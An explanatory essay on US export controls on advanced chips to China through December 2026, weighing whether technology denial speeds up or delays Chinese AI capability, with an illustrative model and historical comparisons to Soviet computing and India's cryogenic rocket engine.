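# National effort and actual capability under technology denial

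## Export controls and the claim that they speed up a rival

Technology denial is the deliberate withholding of goods, tools or know-how from a state, chiefly through export controls. The United States has practised it against China since 2018, first targeting single companies and then, from October 2022, restricting the whole country's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on very large numbers of these chips, so the policy is also an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Critics argue that it may instead speed up Chinese AI, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips will put more money and people into making them, and may reach frontier AI (systems at or near the best in the world) sooner than if it had kept buying.

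### What an export control does

An export control requires a firm to get a government licence before it sends a listed product, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the regulations and decides licence applications. Its licensing policy matters as much as its lists, because trade in a listed product can resume if BIS moves from a "presumption of denial", under which applications normally fail, to case-by-case review.

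Some controls apply to particular products, such as chips above a set performance, which nobody may ship to China without a licence. Others apply to particular buyers. The Entity List is the American list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, and a company added to it can suddenly lose its suppliers. The foreign direct product rule goes further, extending American law to goods that foreign companies make in foreign factories with American technology, which practically every advanced chip factory uses.

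### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

Training a frontier AI model takes more than ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations, most of them simple multiplications that can run at the same time. AI chips are processors designed for this work, and developers link tens of thousands of them to train a model. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them.

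A fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data quickly because its chips are stacked and placed right beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between the two. South Korean and American firms dominate the memory business, so the United States and its allies can withhold this component too.

Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as 14, 7 or 5 nanometres (nm). The number once described a physical dimension but is now mostly a label. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area and less energy for each operation. To reach a smaller node, a factory has to print finer patterns on silicon, which it does with light in a step called lithography. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm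 light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines.

A factory without EUV can still make 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine. TSMC was mass-producing them this way by 2018, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). EUV adds reliability, speed and scale, so a country without it may make a good chip but struggle to make enough of them cheaply. Lithography is also only one of many steps. Industry experts told CSIS that in 2023 all of China's toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm factory needs.

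Chipmaking machines are much easier to deny to a rival than chips. They are heavy, sell in small lots and need experts to install and maintain them, whereas chips are made by the million and are small enough to carry in a suitcase. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a 2025 commentary, describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, reportedly used shell companies to obtain about two million AI-processor components from TSMC before TSMC noticed and stopped production.

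### The controls from 2018 to December 2026

In April 2018 the United States barred its firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and lifted the ban three months later. In May 2019 it put Huawei, a far bigger company, on the Entity List. According to CSIS, the original purpose was to punish Huawei for selling technology to Iran in breach of American sanctions. Under the listing, Intel, Qualcomm and others could still sell Huawei chips that they made outside the United States, and Huawei could still design its own chips for TSMC to produce. In May 2020 the Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule to cut off the chips that Huawei designed itself, and in August it extended the ban to any chip made with American technology. Huawei stockpiled between the two rules, but its revenue still fell by 28.5 per cent from 2020 to 2021.

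Washington was also pressing the Dutch government over EUV exports to China. ASML was ready to ship when its export licence lapsed in 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. CSIS dates an informal Dutch-American agreement on these exports to early 2020.

In December 2020 BIS put SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly anything was unique to those chips. A factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its equipment between the 14 nm and 10 nm generations, so suppliers could truthfully write that their machines also served older nodes, and officials frequently approved the sale. CSIS cites a Reuters count of licences worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. It also cites industry sources who said approvals for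 SMIC's most advanced plants largely stopped only after August 2021. Comparisons of China before and after denial can therefore mislead if they assume that a rule restricted sales from the date it was issued.

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They restricted powerful AI chips, the equipment for making advanced chips and the foreign components that Chinese toolmakers relied on, and they cut advanced factories off from American spare parts, maintenance and expert advice. Earlier controls were meant to stop Chinese chipmaking from advancing. CSIS interprets the 2022 rules as also meant to push it back to a level before 14 nm. In October 2023 BIS extended the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 thresholds. In December 2024 it restricted HBM and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. Allied governments adopted similar measures,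 and the Trump administration blacklisted dozens more Chinese organisations in March 2025.

The United States then reversed its policy for one chip, the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor though no longer the company's best. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to sell it case by case. It later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, on terms that included a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

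Few of the H200 chips reached China. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July that exports had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the obstacle was largely on the Chinese side, where Beijing ran its own import-licensing system. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). James understood that each firm had American permission for up to 100,000 chips and had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same report says that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette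 Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The day before, the administration had acted to restrict another route, in which Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres abroad without importing them. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop firms from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. About 760 H200s would reach the limit. The rule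 took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because officials see a risk that chips will be sent on from there.

At the start of December 2026, the US government was willing to license the H200 for export to China, the Chinese government was admitting very few, and Nvidia was sending none. American law still barred exports of the most advanced chips. The pressure in Congress was for tighter rules. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that senators were considering bills to track chips after sale and to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

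### Who says that denial speeds China up, and who disagrees

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure at the Computex trade fair in Taipei in May 2025 and said that they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, had predicted in March 2023 that China's chip industry would be reborn under the sanctions.

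Nvidia and Huawei both stand to gain from the claim that the controls speed China up. Nvidia once held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market, and its sales there collapsed under the controls, as Chan reported in *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026). Huawei sells the chips that Chinese customers buy instead, and has good reason to present its hardship as national renewal. Huang also makes a separate argument, often heard alongside this one. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). This argument concerns American sales and influence, and it could be right even if the controls were slowing China down.

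The claim also has supporters who do not sell chips. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, who wrote the 2025 CSIS commentary, say that the controls led China to intensify "its existing deeply subsidized development efforts", and that breakthroughs could well follow. They concede that the controls "briefly set back" Chinese chipmaking. Their evidence is mostly a series of Chinese achievements since 2019, including new Huawei phones and a rise in China's share of the world memory-chip market from almost nothing to 5 per cent in five years. These gains are real, but the fact that they came after the controls does not show that the controls caused them. Chinese state media usually present the argument as a warning. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) cites experts who say that American pressure could hasten the shift to domestic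 chips.

Others reply that China's effort was already under way. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015, both before the ZTE ban, so at least part of the later effort would have come anyway. People who make this argument usually add that the controls work. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told Chan that the focus on hardware had been effective in slowing Chinese companies. The 2023 CSIS paper partly supports both sides. It describes self-sufficiency in chips as a top aim of Chinese industrial policy well before 2018, but finds that the actions against ZTE and Huawei made this aim a national security priority.

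In the H200 affair, Beijing held back chips that Chinese internet companies wanted and that Washington was ready to license. This may show that China wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does. It is equally possible that Beijing learned from eight years of denial never again to depend on an American supplier, in which case the drive of 2026 is partly a product of the controls, even where they have loosened. The affair does not quite settle the matter, because choosing between these readings requires an estimate of what China would have done had the denial never begun, which nobody can observe.

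### Two claims in one word

"Acceleration" has two meanings in this dispute. It can mean that denial increases national effort, meaning the money, people, political priority and organisation that a state and its firms put in. It can also mean that denial brings capability forward, so that good chips in quantity, or AI models that match the world's best, arrive earlier. Huang's remark conflates the two, since energy and government support are effort and faster development is capability. American officials have accepted that denial increases effort without accepting that it brings capability forward. In May 2020 the then commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, complained that Huawei had "stepped-up efforts" to get round the Entity List "through an indigenization effort", and added that this effort still depended on American technology.

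A country could in principle gain capability sooner without increasing its total effort. If Chinese chipmakers spend as much on equipment as before but have to buy it at home, domestic toolmakers gain customers and practice they would not otherwise have had, and might improve faster as a result. Establishing whether this has happened on a scale that matters requires evidence beyond budget figures.

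The opposite case, in which effort increases but achieves less, is easier to document. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is a leading Chinese maker of flash memory, the storage in phones and laptops. In May 2021 Nikkei Asia reported, as CSIS recounts, that more than 800 YMTC staff had been working full-time for two years to remove American suppliers from its production. The United States had not yet named YMTC in any export control, but the company had seen what happened to others and was preparing for the same, which economists would call an anticipation effect. New rules in October 2022 still forced it to abandon plans for a 232-layer memory chip, though perhaps only temporarily.

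## How denial can raise effort and still delay capability

Effort can rise while capability falls because two steps separate them. Staff and money, such as those YMTC put into replacing its American suppliers, must first produce usable inputs. For AI, these are good enough chips in large enough numbers, and the machines that make them. Developers must then turn those inputs into capability, such as a model that matches the best in the world.

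In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen finds strong evidence that the controls made both the Chinese government and Chinese companies want better domestic chipmaking equipment. He adds that replacing foreign suppliers sooner "depends upon more than just desire".

### Why effort rises and buys less

Denial raises effort partly through fear. A company that has watched a competitor suddenly lose its suppliers will pay for a second source, even a worse one. Denial also brings customers to domestic suppliers. A chipmaker that would never have risked a production line on a Chinese etching machine will do so once it cannot buy the American one, or doubts it will be able to next year. Governments usually follow with subsidies, because a project that looked wasteful while the foreign product was on sale now counts as a matter of national security.

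The same events reduce conversion, the capability that each unit of effort yields. Inputs become more expensive, as when a factory without EUV needs repeated exposures. Firms also lose know-how. Chinese makers of advanced chips lost foreign help in October 2022. According to CSIS, that help had included factory planning and, its industry sources said, sometimes even contract research on advanced manufacturing processes. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson 1981), a RAND study of Soviet industry, separated the transfer of hardware from the transfer of expertise. The difference matters here because a firm can stockpile machines before a ban takes effect, but not the people who know how to keep them running.

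Much of the extra effort also repeats work already done. Engineers who replace an American valve with an equally good Chinese one have only restored the capability they had before. If several firms do this without telling one another, the country pays to develop the same valve several times.

Technology denial may set back AI less than it sets back chipmaking, because a developer with too few chips can write software that uses them more efficiently or rent computing power abroad. An estimate of how far denial set back Chinese chips may therefore overstate how far it set back Chinese AI models.

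Effort and conversion need not change at the same time either. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 increased China's desire for domestic equipment but left its toolmakers free to hire American experts and buy American components. The controls of 2022 and 2023 then removed much of that help, when Chinese interest was already close to its maximum. If that is right, the early controls may have sped up Chinese toolmaking and the later ones slowed it. CSIS calls this reading plausible but says the available data are not enough to settle it.

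### A simple model

The arithmetic that follows is an illustration. The numbers are invented and do not estimate anything about China.

Let output equal effort multiplied by conversion, and set both to 1 before the denial. If effort then rises by a share *e* and conversion falls by a share *l*, the new output is

(1 + *e*)(1 − *l*)

and output has risen only if this product is above 1. Suppose a state raises its effort by 40 per cent while its conversion halves. Output is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the state spends much more and gets 30 per cent less.

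Rearranging the condition gives the extra effort needed to break even, *l*/(1 − *l*), which rises quickly as the loss grows. Offsetting a 10 per cent loss of conversion takes about 11 per cent more effort, while offsetting a loss of half requires doubling the effort and a loss of three quarters requires quadrupling it. The 40 per cent increase would have more than offset any loss of conversion below about 29 per cent. People who cite China's rising chip budgets as proof of acceleration are therefore giving a figure for *e* but omitting *l*, which matters equally to the answer.

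The model assumes that doubling effort doubles output, so it overestimates what the denied state can produce. Trained engineers are scarce, and money beyond what they can use is largely wasted. However, the model also underestimates future output because it treats conversion as fixed. Suppliers learn by producing, so a larger effort now can raise conversion later.

The effect of denial on capability can change over time. Suppose a state's capability would grow by 1 unit a year without denial. With denial, it grows by only 0.6 units a year for the first five years, while domestic suppliers become established, and by 1.3 units a year after that.

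| Years since denial began | Capability without denial | Capability with denial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 15 | 15.0 | 16.0 |

After five years the denied state is 2 units short of where it would have been without the denial. It then makes up 0.3 units a year, so it catches up at about year 11.7. Observers will say that the policy works if they look in year 5, and that it backfired if they look in year 15. Year 8 is the most confusing time to look, because the state is advancing 30 per cent faster than it would have without the denial but is still 1.1 units behind.

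Whether denial brings an achievement forward depends on how far away the achievement is. Without denial, the state reaches level 9 in year 9. Denial delays that by about seven months but brings level 15 forward by about nine months. If frontier AI is the near target, denial delays it, even while speeding up achievements that come much later.

Catching up also does not make up for the years the rival spent behind. If a government cares about how much capability its rival has had and for how long, the rival's later surplus does not offset its earlier deficit until about year 20.

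### What decides the later rate

The result depends on the later rate of 1.3. At 1.1 the denied state draws level in year 25, at 1.5 it does so in year 9, and at 1 or less it never does. A rate of 1.3 is also harder to reach than it looks. If effort stays 40 per cent higher throughout, conversion is about 43 per cent of its old value in the first five years and has to recover to about 93 per cent afterwards. The state therefore has to regain nearly all the efficiency it had as a customer of the world's best suppliers while keeping up the emergency spending.

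A denied country is more likely to turn effort into capability if it has a large home market, which lets domestic suppliers produce in volume and learn from their failures. It may still get the know-how through hiring, theft or published research, or its engineers may find a route that does not need the denied item. It also helps a great deal if the technology has stopped improving elsewhere, because the country then has a fixed standard to reach.

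But the denying country can tighten its rules whenever the rival finds a way round them. If the frontier moves fast, domestic suppliers can end up expert in a generation of technology that everyone else has abandoned. Suppliers with captive customers also have less reason to improve, and governments tire of paying for the effort. If the denial ends, buyers may go back to the foreign product. China's 2026 import limits on Nvidia's H200 guard against the last of these risks, whether or not Beijing intended this, because an internet company that cannot get Nvidia chips remains a customer for Huawei's.

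### Compared with what?

A claim that denial sped up or slowed down a rival needs a comparison. People in this dispute use three different comparisons and do not always say which one they are using.

The easiest comparison is with the rival's own past. China makes far better chips in 2026 than it did in 2018, but something similar is true of most countries with a chip industry. The denied state in the table more than doubles its capability between years 5 and 8, yet it is still worse off than it would have been without the denial.

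Another comparison is with the leader's present position. This gives the frontier lag, the time the rival takes to match something the leader has already done. The lag matters for the balance of power, but it is an unreliable measure of denial's effect because it also changes when the leader speeds up or slows down for unrelated reasons.

A claim about what denial caused requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Intuition is a poor guide to that, as Chinese solar power illustrates. CSIS notes that the United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment. Had Washington banned those exports early on, many people would now cite China's solar industry as proof that bans backfire. Electric cars followed a similar course with even more foreign help. Tesla set up in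 Shanghai and trained local suppliers, who now also supply its competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees have reportedly moved to Chinese firms. Allen does not claim that controls would have stopped either industry. But both cases show that growth can be very fast without denial, so fast growth under denial is weak evidence that denial caused it.

Researchers can estimate how a company would have fared without the controls by comparing firms that the controls affected with similar firms that they did not. Whole countries have no such comparison group, so we have to rely on history, which offers two cases close enough to be useful.

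### Soviet computing under CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) existed from 1949 to 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of an official American study from 1979, describes it as the informal organisation through which the United States and its allies tried to coordinate their controls on strategic exports to the Communist world. CoCom's controls covered computers, among other goods.

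The Soviet Union began close to the frontier in computing. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) recounts that the country's first stored-program computer ran in 1951, two years after Britain's first, and that it was the third country to put a computer into serial production. By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 of its important M-20 and M-220 computers over about fifteen years, while IBM built more than 14,000 machines of a single series between 1960 and 1963.

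CoCom was in force throughout, but Goodman attributes much of the early lag in computing to Soviet choices. The leadership wanted an independent industry and did not yet see much use for computers outside scientific and engineering calculation. Goodman judges that the armed forces could have had better transistorised machines before 1964 if they had pressed for them. The Soviet government also restricted its own specialists' travel, which cut them off from knowledge that the West was not withholding.

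The major effort began in the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union and its East European allies set out to build Ryad (Russian for "row" or "series"), a family of large general-purpose computers modelled on IBM's System/360. A senior Soviet planner said in 1973 that the project involved 70 to 80 research and production enterprises and several hundred thousand people. It had a head start because the design already existed and had been proven. The IBM software, which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars developing, was also easy to obtain. Even so, according to Goodman, the copying took as long as IBM had needed for the original. The first small batch of one model was back at the factory for redesign within two months. When the partners exhibited six models in Moscow in 1973, only three were said to be in production.

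According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment since declassified, Ryad's first generation reached users seven to eight years after the corresponding IBM machines. The second generation, copied from IBM's next line, was just as late. The agency estimated that the real gap was about four years wider after accounting for quality, quantity and value for money.

These figures look different against each of the three baselines. The Soviet computer industry had done well compared with its own past, and Goodman reports that the partners were broadly satisfied, but it had not gained on the leader. A constant lag means that Soviet mainframes were improving at roughly IBM's pace. Other fields were similar. In the 1970s, when the American government blocked the sale of a $13 million Control Data computer to Moscow, Time reported that Western experts put the Soviet lag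 at three to ten years. In 1985 the CIA estimated the lag at anywhere from three years for internal memory to more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage, and expected it to grow.

The CIA's account also shows how poorly the Soviet Union converted effort into capability. Secrecy kept Soviet institutes from knowing about one another's work, so they duplicated it. Soviet factories struggled to make a whole processor on one chip, so engineers often assembled one from several simpler chips, in ways that Western firms rejected as inefficient. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. American manufacturers credited much of their progress to making millions of chips, which quickly exposes faulty steps in the process, but the Soviet industry was too small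 to learn this way.

Ingenuity made up for some of this. *High-Performance Computing*, a paper written just after the Cold War by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, describes how Soviet designers ran many slow processors in parallel and users worked on better algorithms. Its Russian contributors thought these efforts very successful for high-priority tasks. But the industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western manufacturers were putting well over a million on one. A country in this position can supply a few important projects, but it would have trouble training a frontier AI model or doing anything else that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips at once.

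CoCom may have caused little of the lag. The CIA's long list of reasons for it includes production quotas, timid managers, quarrelling ministries and official fear of what citizens might do with computers, but not export controls. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a Hoover Institution paper, reports that even studies designed to find an effect of the controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of one. It also points out that the United States relaxed its policy in 1969 and tightened it again about ten years later, and that the gap did not close.

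A factory in Yerevan, Armenia, supports their view. The Soviet Union bought it complete from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, an early form of data storage, and took it over in December 1976. The factory was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but according to the CIA it made fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months, under 5 per cent of its rated output for that period. The cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. Even without denial, the Soviet Union turned very little of its effort into capability.

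None of this proves that CoCom had no effect. Controls were only partly eased in 1969, as the blocked Control Data sale shows, so some denial continued in the years that followed. The CIA thought that detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. Goodman and colleagues write that security policies on both sides forced Soviet high-performance computing to develop largely on its own. A Cold War panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found it "not yet possible to assess the impact" of recent changes in the controls, partly because intelligence arrived so late. The Soviet record is good evidence that a huge effort can leave a lag in place, but weak evidence of how far denial lengthened that lag.

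ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that CoCom unintentionally taught the Soviets "to excel at smuggling and reverse-engineering computers". This skill had limits, because factories still had to be able to make the components for a copied design. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), the Soviets eventually admitted that their microelectronics industry could no longer produce the parts for further copies. After four decades of forced and chosen independence, Soviet demand for domestic personal computers collapsed once Western ones became available.

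China is much better placed than the Soviet Union was to turn effort into capability, because it has competing private companies, a vast consumer market and long experience in global supply chains. Levin and colleagues accept that Chinese firms are generally better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet firms were, though they see some of the same organisational faults in China. The Soviet lag of seven or eight years is therefore not a reliable guide to how far Chinese chips will lag.

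### India's cryogenic engine

Denial in the Indian case was narrower, and its beginning is easier to date. A cryogenic engine burns extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, so it suits the upper stage of a rocket that carries heavy satellites to high orbits. In 1991 the Indian space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy such engines and the knowledge to make them from Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad.

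The United States objected that the deal broke international limits on trade in missile technology, and in 1992 it put sanctions on both organisations. Russia gave way in 1993, withholding the know-how and selling India seven finished upper stages instead. India started its own cryogenic project in 1994.

The first flight with an Indian-made engine, in April 2010, failed. The second succeeded on 5 January 2014, a little over twenty years after Russia withdrew the know-how. The Indian engine was the same length as the Russian one and used the same basic working cycle. It was about 50% heavier and slightly less efficient, although the Russian design dated from the Soviet moon programme of the 1960s.

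The denial probably delayed India by less than twenty years, because India would have needed time to master the engine in any case. If learning to build it with Russian help had taken ten years, the delay caused by the denial was about ten. Even a completed transfer can disappoint, as the one to the factory in Yerevan did. Still, it is hard to imagine that India would have flown its own engine later than 2014 if it had received the Russian drawings, training and advice.

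The finished stages flew on Indian rockets from 2001 to 2010, so ISRO could test the rest of the launcher and put satellites into orbit while its engineers worked on the engine. This reduced the effect of the denial, but it may also have made the Indian engine less urgent. A complete embargo might have produced a more intense effort but less capability in the meantime.

Progress after 2014 looks a little like the faster growth in the model. In June 2017 India flew a second cryogenic engine, which had about two and a half times the thrust of the first and used a different, simpler working cycle. But the two projects had overlapped for years, so the short interval between them is weak evidence about the pace of development. The clearer gain was independence, because foreign governments could no longer ground these rockets by withholding an engine. A state that has been cut off once may find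 that worth a long delay, which is one reason a government may continue a programme that is slower than buying the technology.

India also benefited from the slow pace of change in rocket engines. A hydrogen engine much like one from the 1960s was still worth having in 2014, and the rocket that uses it was still flying in October 2026. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up in computing, which changed much faster. By the time Ryad's first generation reached users, IBM had replaced the machine it was copied from, and the Japanese company that sold the Yerevan plant stopped making plated-wire memory in the same year that it handed the plant over. AI chips are much closer to the Soviet case. If China needs ten years to make the equivalent of a chip that Nvidia sells today, it will have regained access to a technology that its competitors stopped using years before.

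## Chinese plans and spending before and after the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the ZTE ban of April 2018. Its effort has grown since then, but estimates of the increase depend heavily on which figures one trusts.

### Plans made before the ZTE ban

In Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, says the industry turned to self-reliance in 1999, after NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. By his account, the American measures of 2018 began a new stage in a policy that was already nearly twenty years old.

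The government's 2006 science and technology plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. It also created state "mega projects", one for high-end chips and basic software and another for the machines and processes that make chips. CSIS notes that these early policies had fewer resources than the later ones. Much more money came in 2014 with the national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan ($21 billion), and in 2015 it invested in AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment.

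In September 2015 China published a technical roadmap for its Made in China 2025 plan that set targets for chipmaking equipment. By 2020, Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the equipment for the 90 to 32 nm generations. By 2025 they were to provide 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm, and China was to build its own immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV machine. Domestic EUV machines were due before 2030. *China's Defiant Chip Strategy*, from the American think tank FPRI, gives the better-known goals for the chips themselves as 40 per cent domestic production in 2020 and 70 per cent in 2025.

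Chinese officials set the EUV target about four years before the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse, so they wanted a domestic machine while Chinese factories could still expect to buy ASML's.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a separate plan for AI. It aimed for China to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. China was therefore aiming to lead the world in AI five years before the American controls on AI chips.

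However, the United States was already denying China some technology before 2018. According to CSIS, American policy had for decades tried to keep the chipmaking equipment that China could buy less advanced than the best available, a policy stated openly in a 2002 government review. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's leading supercomputer. China's plans from 2006 to 2017 therefore show what it wanted under mild denial, which may differ from what it would have wanted under none.

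### Funds and plans since 2018

The government launched a second Big Fund in 2019, with registered capital of about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024, with 344 billion. CSIS gives $35 billion for the second, although 204 billion yuan was worth about $29 billion at the time.

This is steep growth in yuan, but the Chinese economy was growing quickly too. The first fund equalled about 0.22 per cent of that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the second 0.21 per cent and the third 0.25 per cent. The funds also arrived five years apart. Someone who didn't know about ZTE or Huawei would have trouble guessing from this series that anything dramatic had happened in 2018.

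The Big Fund is only part of the support. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* counts 15 local government chip funds worth another $25 billion. It also cites a 2021 estimate by the American chip industry's trade association that direct and indirect subsidies came to more than $50 billion. These totals overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

The purpose of the money changed more clearly. CSIS finds that after the ZTE ban the state moved its support away from the most profitable opportunities and towards products that only foreigners could supply. A State Council directive of July 2020, Document No. 8, made this policy. It exempted most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes, in some cases for ten years, and described imported equipment as something firms must buy only "temporarily". Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt, who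 analysed the directive, concluded that the central government "essentially advocated unlimited support for semiconductor projects".

The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, made chips a top technology priority, and the Party leadership called technological self-sufficiency "a strategic pillar of national development". In October 2025 the Party's proposals for the 15th plan, which runs to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Shortly before the plan's adoption, Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) listed in *Semiconductors* the targets they expected for 2030, including chip sales above 2.4 trillion yuan, half of the world's capacity to make older kinds of chips, and breakthroughs in 3 to 5 nm processes.

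The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims instead to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with targets of more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models well behind the frontier, provided they were cheap and good enough. The policy is therefore good evidence that AI is a political priority, but weak evidence that China is racing to build the most capable system.

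### What Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend

Chinese internet companies pay for most of their own data centres, so state budgets leave out a large part of the national effort. The companies' capital spending (capex) covers long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and servers.

| Capital spending | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 31.5 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | +60% |
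| Tencent | about 13 billion yuan | 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) | +527% |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together | about $114 billion | over $210 billion | +84% |

The Alibaba figures come from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), the Tencent figures from *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (第一财经, 2026), and the American figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The amounts for 2025 are calculated from the growth rates. Alibaba and Tencent together spent 5 to 6 per cent as much as the four American companies in the 2025 quarter, and about 9 per cent as much a year later.

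ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably spends more than either, but it is not listed on a stock exchange and its figures come from leaks. In May 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported an increase that was partly due to higher memory chip prices, with a larger share of the budget going to domestic AI chips. By September the figure under discussion was as much as $70 billion for the year, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026). If ByteDance spends that much, and spreads it evenly over the year, the three Chinese companies together spent a little under a fifth of the American total in the third quarter.

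Alibaba has pledged to invest more than 380 billion yuan (about $57 billion) over three years, and Amazon expects to spend that much every three months in 2026. But Alibaba is spending faster than it pledged, with 118 billion yuan spent from April to September.

American companies, which faced no technology denial, have also increased their spending very fast. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) expects the four American companies to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Chinese spending surged over the same period. Tencent spent more in a single quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2024, when it spent about 77 billion yuan. This surge came years after the controls of 2018, and well after those of 2022, which suggests that the Chinese companies were not mainly reacting to them.

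Tencent's 527 per cent increase is less impressive than it looks, partly because prepayments for equipment were abnormally high in the second and third quarters, according to its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell. Some of the money was therefore paid well before delivery. The increase is also measured from a low base, because Tencent's spending had fallen by about a quarter in the year to September 2025. Its managers blamed that fall on a shortage of AI chips. Denial can therefore lower this indicator while a company is still eager to spend.

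Higher prices have the opposite effect. Alibaba says that more expensive chip components were one reason its spending rose 60 per cent, so the amount of computing it bought rose by less. American companies also pay more for memory, so higher prices distort the growth rates more than they distort the comparison between the two countries.

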